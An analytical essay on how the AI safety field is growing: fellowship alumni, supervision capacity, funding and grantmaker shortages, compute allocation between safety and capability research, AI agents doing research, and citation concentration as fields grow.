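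There is little reliable information on what fellows do after their fellowships. Clay's preliminary figure is that about 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety, and MATS reports the same share for people who took part before 2025. Clay classified jobs using AI tools and personal judgement, and describes the result as a rough indication. He estimates that his sample covers only a third to a half of all alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if nobody outside the sample works in the field, to 93 per cent, if everybody does. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left AI safety have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, so the sample may overstate the share who work in the field.

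Applying the 80 per cent figure to this year's fellows would be a mistake. It would mean that 1,600 to 2,000 of them stayed, and the field would need more new places in one year than its entire headcount in 2025. At its recent growth rate of 40 per cent, the field would add about 440 places. Either the headcount misses a large part of the field, or many of the fellows have done more than one fellowship or never planned to stay, or a much smaller share will find work than in the past.

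### Are managers and operators scarcer than researchers?

The *Generalists* post goes further, arguing that the field already gets less from each additional researcher, especially outside the most talented tenth, and is now short of people for other roles, such as programme managers, founders, communications staff and chiefs of staff. It reports that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while openings for other roles often attract five or fewer qualified applicants, even with hundreds of applications. About seven programmes train some 300 people a year for non-research roles, including journalism and policy. In 2025, *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* had already argued that almost every entry programme was for researchers.

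According to the review, an organisation without a head of operations may be unable to grow at all, so filling that post could allow it to hire several researchers. The review also reports shortages of research managers, security specialists and grantmakers. In policy, it describes a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, but the best public source its author found on governance hiring dated from 2023.

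Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which provides office space and training, also used the *Generalists* post to announce and recruit for a three-month programme for generalists. The post's evidence is their own experience, anecdotes from unnamed organisations and about 30 conversations with senior people. The writers gain if people believe their claim, though none of this makes it false. The review is less obviously self-interested, but its author had worked in AI safety for only four months, in field-building, and warns that she relied heavily on a few sources, especially MATS.

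The shortage of operators also depends on what employers require. In 2024, yams and colleagues found Amplifiers in good supply outside AI safety and reported that organisations often successfully hired people with little experience of the field. The *Generalists* post counts only applicants who are strongly committed to the mission and have meaningful knowledge of AI safety. It accepts outsiders for finance and law but not for programme management, where it says people need to understand the field to spot good opportunities. The review said there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, but a reader objected that environmental, labour and health movements had been building fields for decades. If employers require more knowledge of AI safety than the work needs, they could relieve part of the shortage by relaxing that requirement, without training anyone.

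*AI safety undervalues founders* makes a similar argument about people who start organisations. It argues that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status compared with researchers, which slows the growth of organisations and training programmes. Its author declares a conflict of interest as both a founder and a field-builder, and argues that growth would do good even if it lowered the average quality of researchers. That can be true, as long as the newcomers contribute more than the field loses by supervising them.

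A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that it is unwise to urge juniors to found organisations, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, usually without a mentor to defer to. If so, new organisations would add jobs for juniors but draw their leaders from the same small group of senior people.

The main reply to the claim about generalists is that the field still lacks researchers who can set an agenda for others. Teichman suggests that training more of them may be worth more than training people to work on existing agendas. This can be true even if returns to researchers in general are falling, and the *Generalists* post allows for it by singling out the top tenth. A good agenda also gives other researchers separate problems to work on, which reduces duplication.

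Agenda-setters, or Connectors, are hard to train deliberately. In 2024, MATS had plenty of applicants who wanted to be Connectors, but few were experienced, and interviewees doubted that study and experiments were enough to develop the skill. Aspiring Connectors also need long arguments with experts, which take up more of senior researchers' time. One participant in the discussion of the 2024 report wanted funders to support promising newcomers for three years without requiring a plan. Another replied that money might not be enough if the newcomers had no mentors and no way to find out whether their ideas worked.

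The people who could set research agendas are often the same people who could supervise, run an organisation or give out grants. Calling one of these roles the scarcest doesn't settle which one such a person should take, because each leaves them less time for the others.

### How fast supervision capacity can grow

Newcomers eventually become supervisors, so the shortage might cure itself. How quickly depends on three numbers. If each supervisor guides k juniors, a share p of them become supervisors and training takes T years, capacity grows each year by

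(1 + kp)^(1/T) − 1

as long as every place is full and no supervisor leaves. With three juniors per supervisor, one in four becoming a supervisor and three years of training, 100 supervisors become 175 after three years, which is growth of 21 per cent a year. The remaining juniors either work without supervision or leave.

These figures are assumptions. A period of several years is at least plausible, since yams and colleagues wrote that people usually need years to develop the skills to contribute. A MATS fellowship lasts about ten weeks, so MATS relies heavily on choosing people who are nearly ready. In an alumni survey that MATS ran in 2025, 32 people named better research or technical skills as a benefit, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Fellowships apparently provide some training, but they also help employers identify people who have learned elsewhere.

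Now suppose that 150 newcomers arrive when there are 300 places, and that a new group arrives every three years. If the size of the groups grows by 40 per cent a year, the field's recent growth rate, each group is 2.7 times as large as the one before.

| Year | Supervisors | Places for juniors | Newcomers | Newcomers without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 3 | 138 | 413 | 412 | 0 |
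| 6 | 240 | 721 | 1,129 | 408 |
| 9 | 421 | 1,262 | 3,099 | 1,837 |

Nobody would notice a problem for the first five years, although its cause would already be there. In year 6, more than a third of newcomers would have no supervisor, and in year 9, well over half would lack one. Some of the shortage comes from places left unfilled at the start. If the field had found enough suitable people to fill every place in years 0 and 3, it would have had 919 places in year 6, and about half as many newcomers would have lacked a supervisor. A fellowship that leaves places unfilled today may therefore reduce the number of supervisors several years from now.

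The next table changes one assumption at a time, again with every place full.

| Assumption | Growth in capacity per year |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 21% |
| Half of juniors become supervisors | 36% |
| Each supervisor guides five juniors | 31% |
| Training takes two years | 32% |
| A quarter of supervisors leave every three years | 14% |

None of these keeps up with an intake that grows by 40 per cent a year. To keep up, 58 per cent of juniors would have to become supervisors, with the other assumptions unchanged. Giving each supervisor more juniors works only if the juniors still learn enough. If each supervisor took six juniors and only one in eight juniors became a supervisor, capacity would grow no faster than before.

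Nobody seems to know how many people in AI safety can supervise. If a third of the 1,100 FTEs could, and each guided three juniors for three years, the field could take on about 370 new juniors a year. If the true headcount were twice as large, that number would rise to about 730, still far fewer than the 2,000 or more fellows expected this year. Not all of them will look for a job in the field, but those who do will likely have to wait for a supervisor.

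The field can raise these limits. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity, and has added a track for founders and field-builders. It has around 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort, and many of the mentors have research jobs elsewhere, so running three cohorts may take more of the same people's time. Research managers could take on some of their work. According to the review, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so some researchers could do more good by moving into management. The best argument for training more non-researchers may be that a manager who frees a supervisor's time makes room for more juniors in every research direction that supervisor covers.

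Some supervision can also come from outside AI safety. Teichman's interviewees recommended placing aspiring policy staff in legislators' offices and government agencies, where officials can teach them how institutions work. University professors supervise many of the machine-learning researchers who now write safety papers, which takes no time from staff at safety organisations. Outside supervision helps some research directions more than others. In the debate about three-year funding, one critic had a list of professors willing to supervise work on existential safety. He knew roughly a dozen of them and guessed that only one or two would really let a student explore new approaches to the field's hardest problems. Many computer science departments probably have a good supervisor for a student of robustness, but someone who wants to study agent foundations may have to wait for one of the few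 people already in the field.

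## Do research directions compete for money and computing power?

Whether research directions compete for money depends largely on whose money it is, because few donors or employers will pay for every kind of work. Otherwise, one would expect directions to compete most directly for money, since it moves between uses far more easily than people do.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Most of the money comes from foundations, AI companies and governments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that foundations and other philanthropic donors give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that well over half of it probably comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

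Company spending is harder to see. Anthropic gave no figure for safety research when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It reported that safety received 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If the sample week was typical, safety research used roughly $350 million of that, excluding salaries. This crude estimate suggests that one company's spending on computing power for safety is on the same scale as all philanthropic giving to the field.

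Governments pay for their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and for research elsewhere. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into one programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, as Delaney, Guest and Williams noted in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024).

The sum of these figures would mean little, because philanthropic grants also pay for advocacy and training, while the Anthropic estimate covers only computing power and depends on what the company counts as safety.

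### When money can move

Some of this money can't move between directions. Krakovna's donors, for example, cared about one problem and would not have paid for another. An agency that funds mathematical guarantees can't spend the same budget on lobbying, and a company that pays for research on its own models is unlikely to sponsor a campaign for stricter laws. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, constraints on Coefficient Giving's position keep it from funding whole groups of projects. Those projects would gain nothing if the foundation cut its spending on interpretability.

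Research directions compete for money when one budget covers several of them. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the philanthropic money that its staff probably make many of the field's choices between directions, even if they never describe their decisions that way.

A funder that can move its money between directions can also offset the restrictions other donors put on theirs. Suppose a foundation spends $30 million a year on interpretability and $30 million on evaluations, and a new donor who cares only about interpretability gives that direction $10 million. If the foundation leaves its own grants alone, interpretability has $40 million. If it instead moves $10 million of its own money from interpretability to evaluations, interpretability still has $30 million and evaluations have $40 million. The donor's gift has then increased funding only for evaluations.

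This works only while the foundation has money left to move. If the donor gives $50 million, the foundation can shift its whole $30 million elsewhere, and interpretability still gains $20 million. Restrictions therefore matter most in directions where restricted donors already pay for nearly everything.

### From a shortage of money to a shortage of grantmakers

In 2023, people often said that AI safety was short of money, as Charbel-Raphaël did during the dispute over interpretability. By 2026, they more often complained about a shortage of people, especially senior researchers who could supervise others. Money was still limited, and few people have the job of deciding where it goes.

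*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. If they distribute between $200 million and $900 million a year, each is responsible for $3 million to $30 million. Hazell says that teams often pass up promising opportunities because they lack time. Jake Mendel, who works at Coefficient Giving, similarly says that if the foundation hasn't funded something, there's a good chance that nobody there has had time to think about it.

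A rejected applicant can't tell whether the funder lacked time or money, which may be partly why people in the field have disagreed about which is scarcer. But the two shortages affect research directions differently.

Suppose a grantmaker needs 40 hours to assess a $2 million grant to an established organisation and 20 hours to assess a $50,000 grant to someone working alone. If money is the limit, the smaller grant deserves support whenever it does as much good per dollar as the larger one. If the grantmaker's time is the limit, the smaller grant has to do 20 times as much good per dollar to be as good a use of time, because each hour of assessment allocates $2,500 instead of $50,000. Research directions pursued by large organisations will therefore get money more easily than those pursued by scattered individuals, even if the grantmaker has no preference between the directions.

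Hiring more grantmakers would help, but research and supervision need the same experienced people. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, one governance grantmaker says that moving a senior person into grantmaking is usually not worth the loss of their other work, so foundations tend to hire committed junior people and let them learn. Others in the field worry that the people who judge policy proposals have little experience of advocacy. The grantmaker replied that even advocates get little clear feedback on what worked. That may be true, but the grantmaker also entered grantmaking early in their career, which gives them a reason to favor this view.

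Still, the number of grantmakers can grow quickly from such a small base. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four to ten grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled over the same period. Both grew much faster than AI safety as a whole. But funding could grow even faster, because Anthropic's share sale could bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage. Presumably, shareholders would be able to sell their shares and donate the proceeds.

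### Would a flood of money reward useless work?

Some people think that a sudden increase in funding would do harm even if there were enough staff to distribute it. In 2023, someone asked why people who lobbied politicians for regulation didn't also ask for public research money. One researcher answered that public funding would be worse than no funding.

The researcher argued that politicians can't judge work on alignment (research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), so they would fund it for political reasons or defer to whoever seemed to be an expert. Large sums would attract projects that were about alignment in name only, until these made up more than 90 per cent of the field. Those projects would then set the standard of success, and funders would award grants by that standard. Useful research could continue, but newcomers and outsiders would struggle to find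 it among everything else.

The researcher pointed to cancer research, where the low success rate of clinical trials suggested that much of the money achieved little. Clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works, but alignment has no comparable test, so bad standards could last much longer.

Critics replied that private grantmakers often rely on superficial signs of quality too. Machine learning is a huge field with plenty of public money, and it makes progress because experiments give quick feedback and leading conferences reject most papers. One critic pointed to mathematics in France, which has many secure public posts and nearly as many Fields Medals as the United States. Another participant thought mathematics was the wrong comparison because anyone with the training can check a proof, while a safety paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

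The evidence from cancer is weak, since trials may fail often simply because cancer is hard to treat. The argument about feedback is more persuasive, though it applies to some kinds of research more than others. Someone can show in an afternoon that a filter is no harder to trick than before, whereas a mistaken theory of how future systems will pursue goals might go uncorrected for years. The researcher accepted that work with good feedback can provide a useful foundation, but feared that a field drifting towards such work would ignore the most dangerous problems.

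More money for one research direction could hurt another even if none of it comes from the other's budget. Grantmakers who learn what good research looks like from easily tested directions may start to reject proposals that can't offer the same kind of evidence. This is more likely when they have little time for each proposal and have to judge by appearances. A funder could reduce the risk by setting aside a budget for work that is hard to test and finding separate reviewers for it, but that would require more reviewers, who are already scarce.

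### What AI companies choose to study

Companies don't spread their money evenly either. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category, then asked whether work in that category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

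| Research direction | Papers | What a company gains or risks | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful products | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Insight into how to build better models, and appeal to technical recruits | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | Sales for uses where errors are costly | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers | Stays high |
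| Power-seeking in models | 3 | Limits on models could make them less useful | Rises if models show the behaviour |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers | Rises if methods work |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Little benefit while current methods keep working | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy and safety rules | Rises |
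| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Alarming publicity and possible legal liability | Stays low |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Better cooperation, but blame for failures is unclear | Stays low |
| Control | 0 | A way to use models the company doesn't fully trust | Rises if outsiders show that it works |

The first four directions account for 69 of the 80 papers. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for all four, so this spending probably doesn't reduce funding for research on safety by design. If Anthropic stopped using human feedback, it would have no obvious reason to use the savings to fund mathematicians.

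The count measures publications rather than spending, and it misses some work. A company may keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers. The search also missed some of Google DeepMind's relevant papers on interacting systems because their titles lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of company staff, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce the risks of AI. Their figures are now more than two years old, and the last column is a forecast that should be checked against newer papers.

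Delaney and colleagues conclude that model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design may progress slowly unless governments, universities or philanthropists support them. The study left open how promising each direction is, and a direction may be neglected because it doesn't work, so the finding doesn't show that these three are the best use of outside money.

Outsiders also shouldn't avoid a research direction just because companies are already working on it. A company that designs its own evaluations has a reason to make them easy to pass, and a contractor who wants repeat business has a similar reason. An independent evaluation can be valuable even if companies have already published many of their own, because its value depends partly on who pays for it.

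### Computing power as a shared pool

Research directions need very different amounts of computing power, or compute, which is the work done by the chips that train and run AI models. Someone drafting a treaty needs hardly any, and interpretability researchers can develop many of their methods on small models. Testing a new way to train a large model can take a great deal.

For a group outside the big companies, compute is mostly another expense. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so there are chips for others to rent. Epoch also says the developers' share could grow much larger within a few years.

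Inside a company, safety researchers compete for compute with colleagues who build new models and with customers who want to use the existing ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent of it on serving paying customers. The company manages its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It also says customers want more than it can supply, so safety researchers are unlikely to find much idle capacity. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges this competition for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to the Indian Express.

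The pool of money and computing power is growing fast, though. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If safety had kept a constant 6 per cent share, its spending would have risen fourfold too, and every safety direction could have had more than before. But at any given moment, safety experiments still compete with the training of the next model for the same chips.

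Promises about compute can therefore be hard to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on aligning superintelligence. That amount was fixed, so if the company's total compute later quadrupled, the pledge would equal only a twentieth of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in 2024.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

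In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that can get more compute for safety by taking it from its customers or from *capability research*, meaning work that makes models more powerful. A regulator chooses the split to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must also limit how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

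If x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety and i the share for customers, then

x + s + i = 1.

The model starts with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. It covers the 18 months from when AI can do a programmer's work to when it outperforms top human experts. Total compute doubles every six months.

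All three uses have diminishing returns. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it receives, so halving its share lowers its speed by 29 per cent. Safety researchers learn at a rate, relative to the starting point, of

½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05).

The first half stands for what researchers learn without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

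Some of the danger comes from each month an AI company has powerful models, and some comes from each move to a more powerful one. Safety knowledge reduces both. If the company slows capability research, it has more time to learn before each move, but it also spends longer exposed to the models it already has, and customers wait longer for better ones.

The regulator first takes compute only from customers, allowing the value of the services they receive over the 18 months to fall by 11.5 per cent. This leaves customers with 35.2 per cent of compute and raises safety's share to 14.8 per cent. With almost three times as much compute, safety researchers learn 36 per cent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 per cent.

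Gan then compares the two ways of moving one more percentage point to safety. *Hazard* means the risk added up over the whole period. Customers' losses are measured in units of an index of customer services, and total 3.61 units under the 11.5 per cent limit.

| Who gives up one percentage point of compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
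| Capability research, if customers can use its compute afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can't use it afterwards | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capability research removes a quarter more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety researchers gain time as well as chips. Whether it also means a smaller loss for customers depends on whether they can use capability research's compute when the period ends. If they can use all of it immediately, they lose a lot with each month of delay, so they lose less if the compute is taken from them now. If they can't, they lose little from delay, and some of the compute should come from capability research.

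Timing matters at least as much. Of the schedules Gan tested that take compute only from customers, the best gives safety more than a third of all compute at first and gradually reduces that share to 5 per cent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less when models are still weak and compute is scarce.

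The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and these percentages are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the best schedule lowers it to about 14 per cent, and the choice between customers and capability research stays the same. That choice depends much more on other assumptions, such as how quickly extra services lose value to customers.

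The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, because the loss from slowing it is then small enough to make that the better choice, however much compute customers can use. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's spending on compute in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that, on those accounts, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 per cent includes people who use Claude free of charge. Tom's Hardware subtracted a generous estimate for them, which left at least 66 per cent for training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that was safety research, the rest was about 62 per cent of the total, including the company's everyday use of Claude. Capability research's share could still be above 64 per cent, since the 66 per cent is a minimum, but the accounts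 don't show whether it was.

The model treats safety research as one activity, so it can't show how to divide compute between interpretability and control, but it does show that the total available to both is a choice. If two safety teams compete for 5 per cent of a company's compute, they do so only because the company has reserved the other 95 per cent for customers and capability research. IFP, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a set threshold of risk, companies should have incentives to move resources from it into wider use of AI or into making such research safer.

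### When compute can do research

So far, compute has been a tool for researchers. AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so compute can now partly substitute for researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on the task in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

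That is $22.50 per hour of an agent's work. If each human researcher costs $300,000 a year, the pair's week cost about $11,500, so the agents cost more in total but much less per percentage point. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, who probably worked about a tenth as many hours. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own product and chose the problem. Most importantly, the problem had a score, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked without asking anyone. That is often impossible in research on how a future system might deceive people.

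If AI agents become good at research more generally, the same agents could work on both interpretability and agent foundations. Directions that used to rely on separate groups of specialists would then compete more for the same compute. But the supply of compute could grow much faster than training programmes can add researchers, so all directions might still gain.

In Anthropic's sample week, safety received 12 per cent of the compute for research done by AI, twice its 6 per cent share of all research compute. This may be because training runs for new models use the most compute but need few agents. The figures don't show which safety directions the agents worked on.

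People would still have to judge the results. Suppose a project in direction A or B takes a person 200 hours to carry out, but an expert needs 2 hours to check the results in A and 20 in B. When people do everything, a project takes 202 hours in A and 220 in B, so B is the better choice if its results are worth at least 9 per cent more. If agents carry out the projects and compute is plentiful, people spend time only on checking. B then takes ten times as much of the experts' time as A, so its results have to be worth at least ten times as much for B to be the better choice.

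Cheap research labour could therefore move a field towards whatever is easiest to check, much as critics feared a large increase in funding would. This could happen simply because managers noticed that their experts got through more projects in A, even if nobody decided that B mattered less. Managers could protect B by reserving some experts' time for it or looking for quicker ways to check its results.

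Agents may also strengthen the directions that companies already favour. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can use their newest models for safety research before anyone else can. A foundation that wants more work on interacting AI systems can also pay for agents, but it usually has to wait until a company releases the model, and it needs its own experts to check what the agents produce.

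## Does a larger field spread its own attention too thin?

A research result helps other people only if they read it, check it and use it. This takes time, and researchers don't get more time to read as their field grows. Suppose everyone in a field writes one paper a year and reads 100 of that year's papers. Each person would read 25% of the new papers in a field of 400 people, but only 2.5% in a field of 4,000.

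The average paper has 100 readers in both fields, because newcomers read as well as write. But any two members of the larger field have less reading in common. If people choose papers at random, two people in the small field will have read 25 of the same ones, and two people in the large field only two or three. This makes it harder to know what colleagues know, or to notice that two results contradict each other.

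The average number of readers per paper does fall if people write more without reading more. If AI tools doubled everyone's output, each paper would have 50 readers on average. People also don't choose papers at random. If they cope with the extra papers by reading whatever everyone else cites, a few papers will have thousands of readers and most will have hardly any.

Many papers already go largely unused. According to *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022), fewer than half of the papers in the American Physical Society's journals received more than one citation over the last ten years. Some of the rest probably contain old results that are now in textbooks, so physicists no longer need to cite the original papers.

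### New papers in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined how attention changes as fields grow. They used 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, and the 1.8 billion citations among them, across the 241 subjects in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

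Chu and Evans expected new ideas to struggle in large fields for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and ask how it relates to work they already know. Authors then tie their papers to famous ones, which gather still more citations. Second, new ideas interfere with each other's spread. An idea can become known gradually as people follow references from one paper to another, but if too many ideas arrive at once, none gets enough attention to reach the whole field. They compare this to sand falling on a pile, where one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile if grains fall slowly, but many small slides disrupt each other if they fall fast.

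The citations fit both explanations. In the table, the rank correlation compares the order of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next. It is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A paper disrupts earlier work if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the papers it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
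| Rank correlation of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share with a very high disruption score | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |

The last row covers only the papers from 1980 that ever got that far, which was less likely in a large field. It suggests that in large fields a paper becomes famous almost at once or not at all. That would favour authors who already have an audience over unknown authors whose work needs time to spread.

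Citations also became more concentrated. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations and the bottom half received 43.7 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the bottom half just over 20 per cent. In very large fields, the most-cited papers received, on average, the same number of citations from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer each year.

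Even so, large fields produced more disruptive papers in total. In the table, a field with 1,000 papers has 490 that disrupt earlier work, and one with 100,000 has 13,000. The number of papers with a very high score rises from 88 to 600. If the number of papers grows in proportion to the number of researchers, this roughly sevenfold gain from a hundredfold increase corresponds to a λ of about 0.4 in the earlier formula. Each additional researcher would then still add something, but much less than in a small field.

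### How much of the pattern comes from size?

Chu and Evans observed fields as they grew rather than changing their size, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. For example, fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its central works for good reasons.

*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each field with itself in other years and adjusts for the calendar year. With these corrections, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The uncorrected increase is almost 0.25. More than half of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the passage of time or from lasting differences between fields.

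Chance may explain part of the remaining 0.09. In a small field, a leading paper might receive ten citations one year and seven or thirteen the next by chance alone. The count for a paper that receives 1,000 citations a year will typically vary by only about 3 per cent, so the ranking of the most-cited papers in a large field will be steadier even if its readers behave the same way.

Tracking the same authors as electrical and electronic engineering grew gives better evidence that readers change their behaviour. When the field was ten times as large, a given author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1 per cent and about two points less likely to go to papers in the bottom half. The shift is small for each author, but it can't be due to newcomers with different habits.

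The fall in disruptive papers is the least secure result. The disruption score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and something in its reference list, and c the number that cite only something in that list. A paper counts as disruptive if D is above zero. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that the score falls automatically as reference lists get longer, because the bottom of the fraction can grow without limit and the top cannot. This particular problem affects how high a score is, but not whether it is above zero. Longer lists can also turn a positive score negative, though, since an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both the new one and its predecessors.

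Missing data may also distort the scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are zero and a single citation gives it the highest possible score. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such entries caused the long decline in disruption that Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023. Their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), defends the result and points to nearly 100 studies that found a decline, some without using citations. The dispute is about change over time, but missing references could also affect comparisons by field size. The 49 per cent in small fields would be too high if their records were more often incomplete than those of large fields.

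The evidence on concentration is stronger, because others have found a similar pattern. In *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024), Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues studied 16 sets of papers from 1980 to 2019, most of them on narrower subjects such as cryptography. As the sets grew, citations became more unequal in all of them, and the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. However, the share of papers that nobody had cited within two years fell.

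Houssard and colleagues then built a simulation in which only the growth rate varied. Each new paper took 80 per cent of its references from papers that had already been cited, favouring the most popular, and 20 per cent from recent papers that nobody had cited. Faster growth was enough to concentrate citations and stabilise the top 50. They acknowledge that the simulation can't show how much of the real pattern comes from growth, since no paper in it is better than any other.

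He, Sun and Lu (2023), in *Research Explosion*, found that authors cite more papers than they used to, which suggests that supporting a new paper takes more reading. They also found that in 15 of 20 fields, new papers tended to receive fewer citations as the total literature grew, after allowing for changes in their reference lists. But the size of the total literature is the same for every paper published in a given year, so this estimate can't separate the effect of that size from the effects of anything else that changed over time.

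Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Since 1982, the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring small amounts of protein, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly been stagnant. Biologists keep citing the method because they keep using it, which does no harm if it works. They might still be overlooking better ideas, but a stable list of highly cited papers can't show this.

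Some new work spreads quickly even in crowded fields. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), gives gene editing and deep learning as examples. A small laboratory can test whether a new tool works, so research that is easy to test may more easily find readers as well as funding.

### Where AI safety falls on the scale

AI safety may be one of the smallest fields on this scale or part of one of the largest, depending on how it is defined. The conference data described earlier come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much broader definition in *How we define AI safety tools*, counting any paper that focuses on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects.

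ETO's *AI safety* reports that American authors contributed to 11,829 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles overall, or 9,400 a year. An earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research, which implies roughly 375,000 AI papers a year.

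| What counts as the field | Papers a year | Rank correlation expected at that size | Disruptive papers expected at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the three main conferences, 2026 so far | 999 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Safety papers on ETO's definition, 2019–2024 | about 9,400 | about 0.5 | 27% |
| All papers at the three conferences, 2025 | 12,249 | about 0.5 | 26% |
| All AI research, 2018–2023 | about 375,000 | above 0.74 | below 13% |

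The last two columns apply the trends that Chu and Evans found across other fields. They aren't measurements of AI safety, which wasn't a separate field in the study because Web of Science lists artificial intelligence as one subject.

Which row applies depends on who needs to read a result. If only other safety researchers have to build on a finding about deceptive models, the first row may be a fair guide. But if engineers throughout the industry have to adopt a new safeguard, its inventors need the attention of people who face hundreds of thousands of other papers. The many machine-learning researchers who now write about safety without belonging to safety organisations face those papers too, since safety is only part of what they read.

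So far, safety papers seem to do well in that competition. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. However, a few heavily cited papers could have raised the safety average, and the figure doesn't show who cited the safety articles.

If the supplement's estimate holds for AI safety, an increase in the field's size alone should have a slow effect. The field's staff has recently grown by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years and raise the rank correlation by only 0.09. The simulation by Houssard and colleagues is more concerning because it suggests that the speed of growth matters as well as size. The fastest-growing subject in their data expanded by about 15 per cent a year, whereas the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025. A field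 this young may not have many dominant papers yet, but papers that become famous now could be hard to displace later.

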